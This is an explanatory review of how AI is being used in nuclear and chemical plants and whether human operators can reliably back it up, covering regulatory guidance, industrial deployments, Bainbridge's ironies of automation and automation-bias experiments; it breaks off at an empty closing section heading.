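# Human–AI interaction in high-hazard plants: operator skill, safety culture and joint behaviour

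## High-hazard plants, their operators and the AI now in use

A high-hazard plant is one where a single failure can kill many people or badly pollute the surroundings, such as a nuclear power station or a large chemical works. Operators are the people who monitor and control the plant, usually from a central control room. The companies that run these plants, called operating companies, have begun to give some of the work of operators and engineers to artificial intelligence (AI), software that learns from data or experience to do tasks that would otherwise need human intelligence. They still rely on people to notice and correct the software's errors. Whether people can do that depends partly on what operators' work involves, what protects the plant when they fail, and which tasks AI has actually taken over.

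### The control room

Control-room crews work in shifts, day and night. At a nuclear station, a crew typically includes a supervisor, reactor operators at the panels, and field operators who walk the plant, work valves by hand and report what they find. During normal operation, automatic controllers hold most temperatures, pressures and liquid levels at their set values. Most shifts are uneventful, and the crew watches trends, compares instrument readings, tests standby equipment, and releases pumps and valves for maintenance.

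An upset is a disturbance that pushes the plant off its normal course without yet endangering it, as when a pump stops or a cold front chills a distillation column. The crew usually learns of it from an alarm, a light and sound that signal that a measurement has crossed a limit and someone has to respond. A written procedure gives the likely causes and the first actions. But one fault usually sets off several alarms. A stopped pump changes flows, levels and temperatures further down the line, each with its own alarm, and the crew has to work back from a screenful of alarms to the pump.

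In an emergency, the plant's protection systems act automatically. The crew checks that they have done so, then works through emergency procedures, with one person reading each step aloud and another carrying it out and reporting back. At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, operators misread the state of the reactor and reduced its emergency cooling. Nuclear stations afterwards rewrote their procedures to start from symptoms, such as falling coolant pressure, so that crews can keep the fuel cooled before they know what failed.

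All this depends on instruments that people have good reason to trust. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC's *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), a joint paper by the Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators, notes that reactor operators can memorise the logic circuits behind their panels and readily tell when one malfunctions, for instance by checking it against another instrument. Many AI systems give users no such way to detect faults, because users can see little of how the system gets from its inputs to its output.

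### Protection, the safe state and the safety case

Automatic protection systems act without operator input when a measurement passes a fixed limit. In a reactor, they insert control rods, which absorb neutrons, into the core to stop the chain reaction. In a chemical plant, they may cut off the feed and the heat. The aim is a safe state, in which the plant needs no prompt action. Shutdown is the usual example, but it is not enough by itself for a reactor, because just afterwards the fuel still gives off about six or seven per cent of its full-power heat, which must be removed.

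Engineers assume that any one of these arrangements can fail, including the crew, so they build several independent layers of protection, a principle known as defence in depth. For example, they install two pumps of different designs where one would do, in separate rooms and on separate power supplies. The three regulators expect the same principle to apply to AI, so that safety never depends wholly on a single element.

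A safety case is the documented argument that a plant or system is safe enough to run. It consists of claims (this pump will start when needed), the evidence for them (test records), and the arguments that connect the two. An AI component is harder to cover in a safety case than a pump. An engineer can estimate how often a pump will fail from the history of similar pumps, but CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC stated in 2024 that no method existed to quantify the failure probability of an AI component. Confidence in the system's safety has to come from the rest of the system, for example from simpler equipment that limits what the AI can do.

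### Automation and autonomy

The regulators' paper distinguishes automation from autonomy, two words that people use loosely. Automation is a system that carries out a set task by rules fixed in advance. The paper's example is the reactor protection system, which acts only when a measurement exceeds a defined limit. Autonomy is a system's ability to respond to situations that nobody programmed or anticipated before it went into service. A system can be autonomous without AI, and many AI systems have no autonomy because they only inform a person, who then decides.

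The regulators drew a chart to sort possible uses of AI, with two axes that divide it into four regions. One axis runs from AI that assists human decisions to AI that makes decisions itself, either under a person's supervision or with almost no human involvement. The other shows how seriously a failure of the AI would affect safety or security.

| Region | Effect of an AI failure | Who decides | Example |
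|---|---|---|---|
| One | Little or none on safety or security | People, with help from AI | AI studies turbine maintenance records and proposes jobs to drop; an engineer decides |
| Two | Little or none on safety or security | AI | The same software drops the jobs itself |
| Three | Possibly serious | People, with help from AI | AI helps to design or maintain a safety system |
| Four | Possibly serious | AI | AI-optimised control and protection algorithms |

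The regulators use one example, turbine maintenance, for the whole low-significance half of the chart. Which region it belongs to depends on whether an engineer or the software reduces the maintenance. They chose this example because it looks harmless but may not be. Less maintenance can lead to more false turbine shutdowns, each of which can also shut down the reactor and place needless demands on its safety systems. A tool far from the controls, in the region where regulators may allow the most freedom, can therefore still raise the risk indirectly.

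Regions three and four differ in how much time people have to check the AI's output. When AI helps design a safety system, engineers can check its output before anyone acts on it, though an error they miss could do great harm. When AI controls the plant directly, a person may be able to check its output in principle, but not soon enough. In that case, either the AI has to work or a more robust system has to contain its failure. The chart is a qualitative way of thinking about risk.

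### What AI does in plants in late 2026

In nuclear stations, AI mostly handles documents. The tool with the widest reach is NIVA, the Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant, which the Californian company Atomic Canyon opened to the US nuclear fleet in August 2026 after a six-month pilot. World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* reports that NIVA began with two assistants. One answers plain-language questions from regulatory guides, industry standards and technical reports. The other searches operating experience, the industry's record of past problems and how people responded, by meaning instead of by keyword. Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* reports that NIVA draws on both public regulatory documents and proprietary ones, such as operating records and corrective procedures for equipment.

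A third assistant would deal more directly with plant equipment. It is meant to help staff plan what to do about degraded components or systems. *Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA) Pilot Project* (Austin, 2026) scheduled this troubleshooting module for the second quarter of 2026, but it was still in development at the August launch, with a pilot due later in the year. Austin works for EPRI, the research institute that manages the project. INPO, the US industry's own body for operating standards, sponsors it.

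Adoption has been quick. Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026) quotes an IEEE Spectrum report that nearly all 94 US reactors had the chance to bring AI into their operations during the year and that most did. Nuclearn, a rival supplier, counts more than 65 US partners, and Halldale's *AI Comes to Nuclear Plant Operator Simulators* notes that it is also helping to put AI into operators' training simulators. Some companies build their own tools. Burkett's *AI at work* (2025) describes assistants that Southern Nuclear employees made for maintenance, operations and safety, with thousands of documented uses. None of these figures shows how often the answers are wrong or how often staff check them. The language models from Nuclearn and NIVA are kept out of plant operations, but the turbine example applies to them as well, because an engineer who plans a repair from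 an incomplete search has made the error before the repair begins.

AI is also used in engineering calculations, which bear more directly on the reactor. The consultancy ScottMadden finds some of the strongest evidence of lasting value in software that optimises the arrangement of fuel in the core. Operating companies have used this software across fleets for several fuel cycles. Nuclear News' *Blue Wave recognized with IAEA innovation award* describes another such tool, which forecasts how close the fuel in a boiling water reactor will come to its thermal limits.

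Fault diagnosis with generative AI is at the research stage. Enlit World's *New AI tool could change how nuclear plant workers solve problems* describes work by engineers at Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago, to combine their diagnostic tool PRO-AID with generative AI so that operators get a plain-language explanation of the fault. The regulators' 2024 paper discusses AI advice to operators in a nuclear control room as a hypothetical case. No standard dealt specifically with this use at the time, and the paper suggests that an operating company start from the existing standards for control rooms and software and look for gaps.

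Chemical plants have gone further and let AI control valves. The fullest account comes from Yokkaichi in Japan, where ENEOS Materials makes butadiene, a flammable raw material for synthetic rubber. A distillation column separates the butadiene from substances with nearly the same boiling point. The plant has to keep the liquid in the column at a steady level while using as much waste heat as it can, and changes in the weather kept disturbing this balance. Conventional controllers could not manage two of the valves, so operators set them by hand.

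The control-system maker Yokogawa trained an AI for the job by reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error which actions score well against a chosen goal. The trials took place on a simulator of the plant. At first, operators typed the AI's proposed valve settings into the control system themselves, which made it a decision support system, software that recommends actions and leaves a person to take them. Engineers then connected the AI directly to the control system, and it ran for 35 days in early 2022 and, after a maintenance shutdown, for most of the following year. Yokogawa (2023) announced the AI's formal adoption and reported that it used 40 per cent less steam than manual control, with no problems across seasonal temperature changes of about 40°C. The company also said that the same model stayed in use after maintenance had altered the plant, but it later described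 a new version starting up after that shutdown.

That later account, Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, is a supplier's publicity, but it includes interviews with the people who run the column. During the 35 days, several operators telephoned a colleague to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it moved the valves in ways they had not thought of. They have since grown comfortable with it, and one member of the team puts its reliability at 100 per cent. The staff say that if something goes wrong, the plant has its safety instrumentation and they can switch back to normal control. But normal control could not handle those two valves, so after switching back an operator would have to work them by hand again.

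ENEOS, the parent group's oil company, runs a larger application at its Kawasaki refinery, built with the software company Preferred Networks. According to ENEOS (2024), an AI has controlled a crude oil distillation unit there since January 2024, monitoring 24 key operating factors and adjusting 13 valves at once. The unit has as many as 930 sensors. The company says it wants operation "independent of human skills" because experienced operators are growing scarce. ENEOS's *Automatic plant operation by Artificial Intelligence (AI)* lists this unit and a butadiene unit as in regular operation. At Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, several AI agents control the removal of acid gases from natural gas. Yokogawa (2025) reported savings of 10 to 15 per cent in steam and in amine, the absorbing chemical, and far fewer manual interventions, while a detailed evaluation was still going on.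 The announcements from all three sites give results for stability and savings, but not for how often an operator had to take over or how well it went.

Researchers have begun to test direct control of a reactor by AI. In July 2026 Idaho National Laboratory's *Researchers achieve remote, autonomous power control of a research reactor* (2026) described a test on PUR-1, a low-power research reactor at Purdue University in Indiana. The team, working from Idaho, first used an ordinary automatic control loop and then added a reinforcement learning model. The system calculated movements of an auxiliary control rod and sent them to the reactor to smooth out small fluctuations in power, and nobody at Purdue moved a rod by hand. The reactor's own safety systems could override it throughout. A steady, low-power reactor with this protection is very different from a power station during an upset. The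 laboratory next plans to demonstrate an AI-driven autonomous reactor through PROMETHEUS, a project with the chipmaker NVIDIA (POWER, 2026).

Yokkaichi, Fadhili and Purdue share one design choice. Each put AI in charge of ordinary control and left conventional protection in place behind it.

### The 2023 regulatory sandbox

British regulators examined some of the human issues these systems raise before most of the systems existed. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) and the Environment Agency used a government grant to run an eight-month regulatory sandbox, which they describe as the first in the nuclear industry worldwide. In a regulatory sandbox, companies and regulators explore together how an innovation could gain acceptance, while the regulator stays free to decide later as it sees fit. The regulators' report, *Pilot of a regulatory sandbox on artificial intelligence in the nuclear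 sector*, describes workshops rather than trials of working software, and stresses that the findings are not formal regulatory positions.

An expert panel had decided that studying particular uses of AI would be more informative than studying AI in general, and chose two. Adelard, which specialises in safety cases, then wrote parts of a mock safety, security and environment case. Its top claim was that the system is acceptably safe, secure and environmentally sound. The supporting claims were that the requirements are adequate, and that the system meets them at the start and will continue to meet them. Participants challenged the proposals in a first workshop, picked four topics for each use, and examined those in detail in smaller sessions.

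The first use was structural inspection, where human inspectors, supported by modelling, find defects in plant components with a probability of around 90 per cent. AI could advise them where to look or have the authority to decide that a component needs no inspection. The second was a robotic glovebox, a sealed enclosure for highly radioactive material that technicians now process by hand. Robot arms would handle the material, either with a person steering and the AI resisting dangerous movements, or with the AI doing the whole task under remote supervision.

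For the inspection case, the group asked what designers, operators and the operating company would need to know. Somebody has to be able to interpret the AI's output and overrule it, and the group recognised that this person might then have to justify the decision. Doing this depends as much on culture as on knowledge, so the report lists AI expertise, operating experience and a "challenging safety, security and environmental culture" as equally important needs. It also includes loss of the skill base among the unintended consequences that a hazard analysis should cover.

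Both uses made the interaction between people and the system complex. For inspection, the group outlined arrangements ranging from AI as one more input to an expert panel to AI that makes continuous decisions nobody reviews, and suggested that a panel member might speak for the AI's output. For the glovebox, it had to ask how the AI hands over to a person, how the two recover from a fault, and what the safe state is. The group wanted the system to put itself into that state and give the operator time to think. It held that operation should need people only when the AI enters an undefined fault condition, which leaves operators to handle the failures nobody foresaw.

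## Can a person be the backup when AI fails?

Operating companies and regulators often justify giving a task to AI by pointing to the person who can step in when it goes wrong. Written out in full, the argument has one premise about the AI, that it will sometimes fail, and five about the person. The person will:

1. notice the failure;
2. understand the plant well enough to see what the failure has done to it;
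3. be able to act;
4. be willing and permitted to act;
5. do all this in time.

A real backup has to meet all five of these conditions in the same event. The Yokkaichi operators noticed the AI behaving oddly but were not sure they were allowed to stop it, so they telephoned to ask. If the AI had been wrong, the plant would have kept drifting while they waited for permission.

The sandbox group that ONR and the Environment Agency convened in 2023 advised users to assume that the AI component has failed, with a probability of 1, wherever the consequences could be significant. Safety then depends on the rest of the system, which often includes a person.

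When a chemical site relies on an operator to act, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, treats that operator as part of the safety system. HSE's *Control systems* gives the usual assumption that the operator will fail to take the correct action one time in ten, even in a well-designed system. So if an AI needs correcting once a year, the operator will fail to correct it once every ten years on average. If the five conditions were independent, the operator would have to meet each of them about 98 times in 100 to do even that well. But a fault that is hard to notice is often hard to diagnose as well, and late notice leaves less time for everything else. HSE's figure is also a planning assumption for plant operators in general, not a measurement of people supervising AI.

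### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account of why these conditions are hard to meet. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote mainly about process plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. In five pages, she reasons from other people's studies and reports no experiment of her own.

Designers who think operators are unreliable try to automate the job away, but they never manage to automate all of it. Operators are left with the tasks that the designers could not work out how to automate. These tasks are an arbitrary collection that usually includes watching the automatic system for faults and taking over when it fails.

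Taking over from an AI requires skills that the operator no longer uses. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level with a few well-timed actions, while a novice overshoots and makes it oscillate around the target. This skill fades without practice, so an expert who has spent years watching a screen may handle the controls like a novice. If the plant then responds badly, the operator cannot easily tell whether the cause is a fault in the plant or their own handling. People also usually have to take over when something is already wrong, which requires more skill than normal operation.

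Operators' knowledge of the plant suffers in a similar way. People learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing what happens, and they recall best what they use often. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of the time relied on the skills of operators who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would not have those skills. Operators also need to know the plant's current state. Operators who controlled a process by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for it. Someone who must take over immediately has to make decisions with much less information.

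Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where little happened. Operators therefore need an alarm to alert them to faults, but someone must still notice when the alarm fails. A more fundamental problem is that operators cannot check the computer's decisions one by one as it makes them, because the company installed it to decide faster or better than a person. They can at most judge whether the results look acceptable, and if their judgement was not good enough to make the decision, it may not be good enough to check it.

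Bainbridge concludes that automation gives operators a job that only someone actively controlling the plant could do. The better the automation works, the less often operators intervene, and the more the company may have to spend on training them to intervene when it fails. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) restates the argument four decades later and stresses that unskilled supervisors would not know what to look for.

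Bainbridge's points about attention, practice and time concern people, so they hold whatever kind of machine people supervise. Learning systems change the problem of leftover tasks, mostly for the worse. In 1983, people kept the tasks for which nobody could write rules. Companies now want learning systems precisely because they can take over such tasks. Setting the two valves at Yokkaichi by hand was a leftover task in Bainbridge's sense and kept the operators in practice, but the AI now does it.

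Bainbridge's account of checking does not apply unchanged to learning systems. She assumed that somebody had fully specified the computer's decisions, so a person with enough time could work out afterwards whether it had followed its rules. A learning system may have no such rules to compare with its behaviour. One of her remedies was to make the computer decide by methods and at a speed that the operator can follow, even if that made it less efficient. Applied strictly, this would exclude many learning systems.

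Bainbridge also wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, because a controller can hide a fault by compensating for it until it can no longer do so. Learning systems can also get worse without breaking down. The sandbox group said that ageing motors, changes in lighting and small changes in training data could significantly alter an AI's performance. Practice has become easier to arrange, though, because a company that trains an AI on a simulator of its plant, as Yokogawa did, has a simulator that operators might use as well.

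### Minutes needed and minutes available

The time condition can be checked with simple arithmetic. Suppose an AI controls the cooling of a tank whose contents heat themselves, and a cooling pipe slowly blocks. The AI keeps the temperature normal by opening the cooling valve wider, until the valve is fully open and the temperature starts to climb. The tank will reach its safety limit 45 minutes after the blockage began. Emergency cooling takes five minutes to work, so someone has to go out on the plant and open its valve by minute 40. Consider two versions of this plant, one with an alarm that sounds when the cooling valve is open unusually wide and one with an alarm only on the temperature.

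| Step | Minutes it takes | Clock, with an alarm on the valve | Clock, with an alarm on temperature only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm sounds | 6 or 16 | 6 | 16 |
| Operator breaks off other work and reads the alarm | 2 | 8 | 18 |
| Crew finds the cause and chooses a response | 15 | 23 | 33 |
| Field operator walks to the emergency valve | 8 | 31 | 41 |
| Field operator opens the valve | 2 | 33 | 43 |
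| Latest useful moment | | 40 | 40 |

The crew has seven minutes to spare if there is an alarm on the valve, but is three minutes late if the only alarm is on temperature, even though it works just as fast. The temperature alarm sounds later because the AI at first keeps the temperature within its limit. For this situation, Bainbridge advised having the automatic system monitor for unusual movements as well as for readings that cross a limit.

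Better displays can also save time. Slides from a 2026 conference of IAPSAM, an association for specialists in probabilistic safety assessment, summarise a 2005 study of chemical plant control by Errington and colleagues. People using an interface designed by human factors methods completed scenarios 7.5 minutes (41 per cent) faster than with a traditional one, which implies about 11 minutes instead of 18. They dealt successfully with 96 per cent of the failures, and in 48 per cent of cases recognised the failure before the first process alarm. A saving of that size would let the late crew in the example act in time. But times vary between crews, and diagnosis time varies most. If finding the cause took 25 minutes instead of 15, the crew with the early alarm would be late too.

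Nuclear designers avoid relying on such estimates for the first half-hour. In Britain, the rule is in ONR's *Safety Assessment Principles for Nuclear Facilities* (2014), which inspectors use to judge safety cases. ONR's *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), a guide to applying the principles, quotes it: "no human intervention should be necessary for approximately 30 minutes" after a safety system starts. Designers therefore have to give automatic systems enough capacity, such as cooling water, to cope alone for that long. The guide cites the same figure from Western European regulators, as well as International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) guidance that suggests 30 minutes for actions in the control room and 60 for actions out on the plant.

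The figure is a design principle, and ONR says it does not come from measurements of how long operators need. It is based on the premise that people are most likely to err just after an event begins, when many alarms are sounding and they do not yet know what is happening. The designer may not count on operators to act sooner, but they are still allowed to. They can start a safety system before it starts automatically, or try to restore one that has failed, though the design should prevent them from cancelling one that is working correctly.

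If the tank stood on a nuclear site, the designer would not credit any operator action until 30 minutes after the valve alarm, which sounds at minute 6. Reaching and operating the valve takes another ten minutes, so the crew would be assumed to finish at minute 46, six minutes too late. The safety case could not credit the crew, even though they would probably have finished by minute 33, and the operating company would have to make the emergency cooling automatic or argue for an exception.

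ONR is now replacing these principles. ONR's *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles* (2026) set 18 September as the end of the consultation and said the final version was expected in December. The draft, ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), keeps the half-hour unless the company can justify something else, but counts it from the fault rather than from when the operator receives the signal, as the current guide does. The difference matters when automation hides a fault. On the tank with only a temperature alarm, 16 of the 30 minutes would pass before anybody knew of the problem. Companies would still have to show that people can do what the safety case requires of them in the time available. In the draft, ONR also wants designers to allow for the time and information people need to understand the situation when they take over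 from failed automation.

Some people can act safely in less than half an hour. ONR gives the example of a crane driver who is already at the controls, can see clearly what has gone wrong, and always needs only to stop the crane. If an AI drove the crane and the driver watched from a desk, the driver would no longer be engaged in the task, and the argument that they could respond quickly would be much weaker.

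Nextgov's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission to examine more nuanced requirements for AI* (2025) quotes Dennis, who spoke for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), calling the industry's existing safety and engineering principles a "perfect starting point" for AI. The half-hour rule supports that view, because it concerns how people behave under stress and applies whatever kind of machine has failed. Under that rule, automatic protection, not a person, is the backup for fast faults in a nuclear station. People remain the backup for slower faults, events outside the design, and desk work. An engineer checking an AI's search of old maintenance records may have days, but no alarm will sound if the search missed something.

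### Three answers

Opinions differ on how much to ask of people, given these limits. One answer is to have people keep making the decisions, with AI as an adviser, so that they keep some practice in judging the plant. A company that leaves decisions to people and conventional systems also does not have to prove how reliable the AI is, which nobody yet knows how to do. At an NRC conference in 2026, the session *Me, Myself, and AI* included a talk by Andreas Bye of Norway's Institute for Energy Technology subtitled "How Human-in-the-Loop Enables Faster Deployment". A related abstract by Bye, in *AI and Operational Boundaries*, leaves open which control loops AI could enter.

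But Bainbridge argued that people who follow a computer's advice react more slowly and act in a less integrated way than people who decide unaided, and that they get no practice in thinking for themselves. If they merely carry out the computer's instructions, a more reliable device could replace them. Bainbridge also reports a study by Ephrath in which operators performed worse with computer aid, because they made the decisions anyway and then had to check the computer as well. So this answer suits decisions slow enough for people to form their own view, such as which welds to inspect. It suits the Kawasaki refinery much less, because an AI there adjusts 13 valves at once.

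The sandbox group preferred to have the system put itself into a safe state and call people only for undefined faults. This has the great advantage of removing time pressure, because the operator comes to a plant that has already stopped and can spend an hour on the diagnosis. The AI also does not have to detect its own failure. ONR and the Environment Agency describe separate monitoring equipment of a different kind, which would switch the AI to a safe or slow mode when it left a defined envelope of operation. For the robotic glovebox, the main engineering change under discussion was a containment strong enough to withstand any force a faulty robot arm could exert, so that an undetected error would still do no harm outside. Bainbridge also recommended automatic shutdown wherever it is simple and cheap.

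The weakness of this approach is that people must handle faults nobody has defined, so they have no specific procedure to follow, and an operator whom the system calls once every two years will be out of practice. The envelope also detects only outputs outside its limits, so it misses those that are wrong but plausible. Needless stops reduce production and sometimes safety, as the false turbine shutdowns in the regulators' 2024 example showed, and they give the company a reason to widen the envelope.

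404 Media's *Atoms for Algorithms* reported on a talk by Rian Bahran, the US Department of Energy's deputy assistant secretary for nuclear reactors, at an IAEA symposium in Vienna in December 2025. Bahran showed a slide with an estimate of less than five per cent "human intervention during normal operations". He described AI that would interpret operating data in real time, detect small deviations and recommend action before they grew.

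There is a serious case for this. Automatic controllers already do most of the work on an ordinary shift, and people cannot make mistakes in actions they do not have to take. A system that detected the blocked pipe in its first minute would give the crew far more time than either alarm did. Many new reactors also have passive safety systems, which cool the fuel by gravity or natural circulation and so demand less of people in an emergency. Morrow and Hughes Green, who work on human factors at the NRC, see opportunities for greater safety margins in such systems and in more automation (*The human factor in licensing and operating the next generation of nuclear plants*, 2026). The NRC is preparing for smaller crews. Its *Advanced Reactor Operator Licensing* (2026) lists alternatives to minimum staffing, and remote and autonomous operation, among the questions the agency expects.

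The slide's figure describes normal operation, but a backup is needed when operation stops being normal. Crews also learn the plant during normal operation. 404 Media's article does not explain what the five per cent is a share of. If it were working time, it would come to 36 minutes in a 12-hour shift, which could keep operators in practice only if they spent it on emergency skills. Sofia Guerra, a nuclear safety specialist who attended the talk, told 404 Media of a fear that small AI mistakes would cascade, and of people "losing the know-how and safety culture to act as required".

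Verma and Williams (2025), in *Towards an AI Observatory for the Nuclear Sector*, suspect that a vision of plants with no human safety component is driving the use of AI in the nuclear industry, which has long regarded its workers as an essential safety system. The owner of a plant that needed no people would have to show that the machinery was safe by itself, rather than argue that a person could back it up. The owner would have no failure probability for the AI on which to base that case.

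### The AI Now Institute's case against haste

A few weeks earlier, in November 2025, Guerra and Khlaaf had made a broader argument in a report with the AI Now Institute, an American policy research organisation, on the rush to build reactors to power data centres. The report deals mainly with licensing and barely covers control rooms. They object to loosening long-established limits on radiation risk, using language models to draft licensing documents, and setting schedules that rely on reactor designs with little or no operating record.

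Guerra and Khlaaf's case against AI drafting also bears on whether people can serve as the backup. They quote Lloyd's Register, a company that certifies ships and industrial plant, promising permitting documents "ready for review and refinement". The people checking the AI's work here are engineers, who have far more time than operators. Guerra and Khlaaf answer that the purpose of licensing is to make people reason about the plant's safety, compare possible designs and explain why the plant is safe. A company that has software write the argument may get the document without gaining that understanding, and a minute error in the document can have cascading consequences. If they are right, the harm could reach the control room years later, because the operating limits and procedures that crews follow come from the safety case.

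They go further and say that AI drafting cannot serve these purposes, which seems too strong. Licensing files also contain much description and cross-referencing, and engineers can use AI for those parts while still doing the reasoning themselves. The companies and agencies they criticise do not appear to have answered the report directly, but Britain's nuclear regulator is more permissive. ONR (2025) planned "AI-enhanced drafting" for the revision of its safety principles. Under the 2026 draft, safety cases may include AI-generated material if the owner checks that it is fit for its purpose and tells readers where AI substantially influenced the content or analysis. That safeguard works only if the owner's engineers can spot errors in a well-written draft, which they will be less able to do if they no longer write such documents themselves.

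### When stopping is dangerous or impossible

An automatic safe state is the best default of the three answers, because people don't have to act in the minutes when they are most likely to err. But some processes have no such state. Bainbridge's example is an aircraft in flight, which somebody or something has to keep flying.

A reactor is an intermediate case, because its fuel still needs cooling after shutdown. In the 2026 draft, ONR therefore asks for designs that depend as little as possible on outside sources of energy, and for an analysis of what happens if both the normal and back-up supplies of services such as electricity and water fail. Part of the analysis is to judge whether people would have time to restore a supply before serious harm occurred. This again means comparing the time needed with the time available, usually in hours rather than minutes.

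In some chemical plants, the reaction keeps producing heat after the feed stops, so a shutdown that also stopped the cooling would make matters worse. For chemical processes on nuclear sites, ONR's draft recommends reactions that absorb heat or that change slowly compared with the equipment controlling them, as little stored energy as possible, and buffer storage between stages, all of which give people more time. In offshore drilling, too, stopping the drill does not remove the pressure in the well. *Technical solutions for human monitoring and control in automated drilling operations*, from Havtil, Norway's offshore safety regulator, warns that dangerous conditions can develop rapidly if operators cannot see what the automated system is doing, why, and when they need to intervene.

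For processes that must keep running, Bainbridge argued that the right response depends on how quickly a failure develops. If it develops within seconds, the plant needs a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs. If engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, the plant should not be built. If operators have a few minutes, they can gain time with responses they have practised until they no longer need to think about them. This takes frequent sessions on a realistic simulator, and enough knowledge of how the system fails to ensure that the training covers every category of failure. If the response involves more actions than a crew can complete in the time, automation has to perform some of them.

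The same reasoning limits where a company can use AI. If a process cannot stop, a conventional controller, even an inefficient one, or operators who are in practice at manual control must be able to hold it steady when the AI fails. At Yokkaichi, safety instrumentation still protects the plant if people cannot manage the two valves. On a process with no safe state, the operators could be the last protection, and the company would have to keep them in practice at the task it had given to the AI.

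## Complacency and automation bias

Operators can correct an AI's failure only if they notice it. They miss failures for several reasons, and the right remedy depends on the reason. Writers on automation often conflate two of these reasons, complacency and automation bias.

Complacency is checking an automated system less than the risk warrants because it usually works. Automation bias is relying on a machine's advice, or its silence, instead of looking for evidence oneself. Automation bias affects a particular decision, whereas complacency is a pattern over time, so an operator can be complacent for years without harm if the AI doesn't fail. An operator shows both when they stop looking at the gauges because they are sure the AI would have raised an alarm.

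Automation bias leads to errors of omission, where a person does nothing about a problem because the machine raised no alarm, and errors of commission, where a person follows wrong advice although better evidence was available. In *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009) link omissions to undue reliance on a warning system and commissions to undue compliance with it. Reliance means taking the absence of a warning as a sign that all is well, and compliance means acting when the system gives a warning.

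Suppose an AI watches a pump for leaks, and the operator misses one. The explanation could be any of these:

| What happened | Name | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| The operator rarely looked at the pressure reading, because the AI had been right all year | Complacency | Records of checks fall below the rate the risk calls for |
| The pressure was visibly falling, but the AI gave no alarm and the operator concluded that nothing was wrong | Automation bias (omission) | Operators without the AI catch the same leak |
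| The AI blamed a faulty sensor, and the operator accepted this without looking at the second sensor | Automation bias (commission) | The operator acted without opening the contrary evidence |
| The operator checked every hour, as the risk warranted, and the leak started between checks | Justified reliance | The checking rate was right |
| At four in the morning the operator looked at the reading and did not take it in | Fatigue | Tired operators miss as many leaks without the AI |
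| The AI gave a correct alarm, and the operator dismissed it after a week of false ones | Distrust | The operator rejects good advice too |

An accident investigator may struggle to tell automation bias from ordinary inattention, since both can lead to a missed leak. The surest way to separate them is to compare people who have an automated aid with people who do the same task without it.

### The founding experiments

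In an experiment published in 1993, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had 40 people work on a computer flight simulation for four half-hour sessions. The participants steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic system monitored the aircraft for malfunctions. The system missed some, which the participants then had to catch. Its reliability stayed constant for some people, either high or low, and alternated between the two for others. After about 20 minutes, the people with constant reliability were substantially worse at catching the system's failures than those with alternating reliability. When people only had to monitor, they caught failures very efficiently, and the pattern of reliability made no difference.

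The participants could see the failures, but their manual tasks took their attention. A control-room operator with an AI running one part of the plant is usually in the same position. These results do not show that a company should assign someone only to watch the AI, because the sessions lasted half an hour, about as long as people could keep an effective watch in the experiments that Bainbridge cited.

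Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published the comparison with unaided people in 1999. Skitka describes the design in *Automation*, a report to NASA. Eighty students used a joystick to follow a moving target, and had to press buttons when they passed points on a map or a gauge went into the red. Half of them had an aid that announced these events and told them what to do. They knew that the aid could be wrong and that the map and gauges were always right. Of the 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for another six.

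Students missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events with the aid and 0.18 without it. With the aid, they also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six.

Even so, the aid helped on balance. Students who had it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for students without it. They got about 11 more right on the 88 events where the aid worked, and about six fewer on the 12 where it failed. An aid like this would do net harm if the mistakes it caused were about twice as harmful as the ones it prevented. That is quite possible in a plant, where an AI is likely to fail on unusual events that people also have the least practice handling.

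On average, the students underestimated the aid, thinking it announced 81 per cent of events when it announced 94 per cent. But those who felt that it had relieved them of responsibility for the gauges and map made more errors of both kinds. They seem to have left part of the work to the aid, as people can with a colleague they do not much trust.

Skitka also asked whether people discount contrary evidence or never look at it. In a questionnaire, 61 students imagined themselves as shift supervisors at a nuclear station where the computer and the gauges gave conflicting readings on whether the core was overheating. Each question stated how often each source was right. The students tended to favour whichever source indicated a need to shut down, most strongly when a mistake could release radioactivity, and showed no preference for the computer. Skitka concludes that people in the flight task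 followed wrong advice because they failed to look at the other instruments. A questionnaire cannot show how a real crew would behave, and this one gave the students both readings, so it did not test whether they would check the gauges themselves.

Professionals also show automation bias. Stein (2026), in *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, describes cockpit simulations in which pilots followed false engine alerts and shut the engine down, although they had earlier said they would not. An operating company therefore learns little by asking its operators whether they would question the AI.

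Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed this research in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010). They found complacency in experts as well as novices, mainly when several tasks compete for attention, and concluded that simple practice does not overcome it. They also found automation bias in experts, novices and teams, and concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent it. They argued that the two overlap because both depend on where people direct their attention.

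All these experiments condense long periods of work into short sessions. In the flight task, the aid failed on 12 of 100 events, in sessions of little more than an hour. Plant operators know their equipment far better than students know a simulation, and have much more at stake, but they may also work with an AI for months before it makes a serious error. Nobody has measured the net effect of these differences.

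### How much checking is enough?

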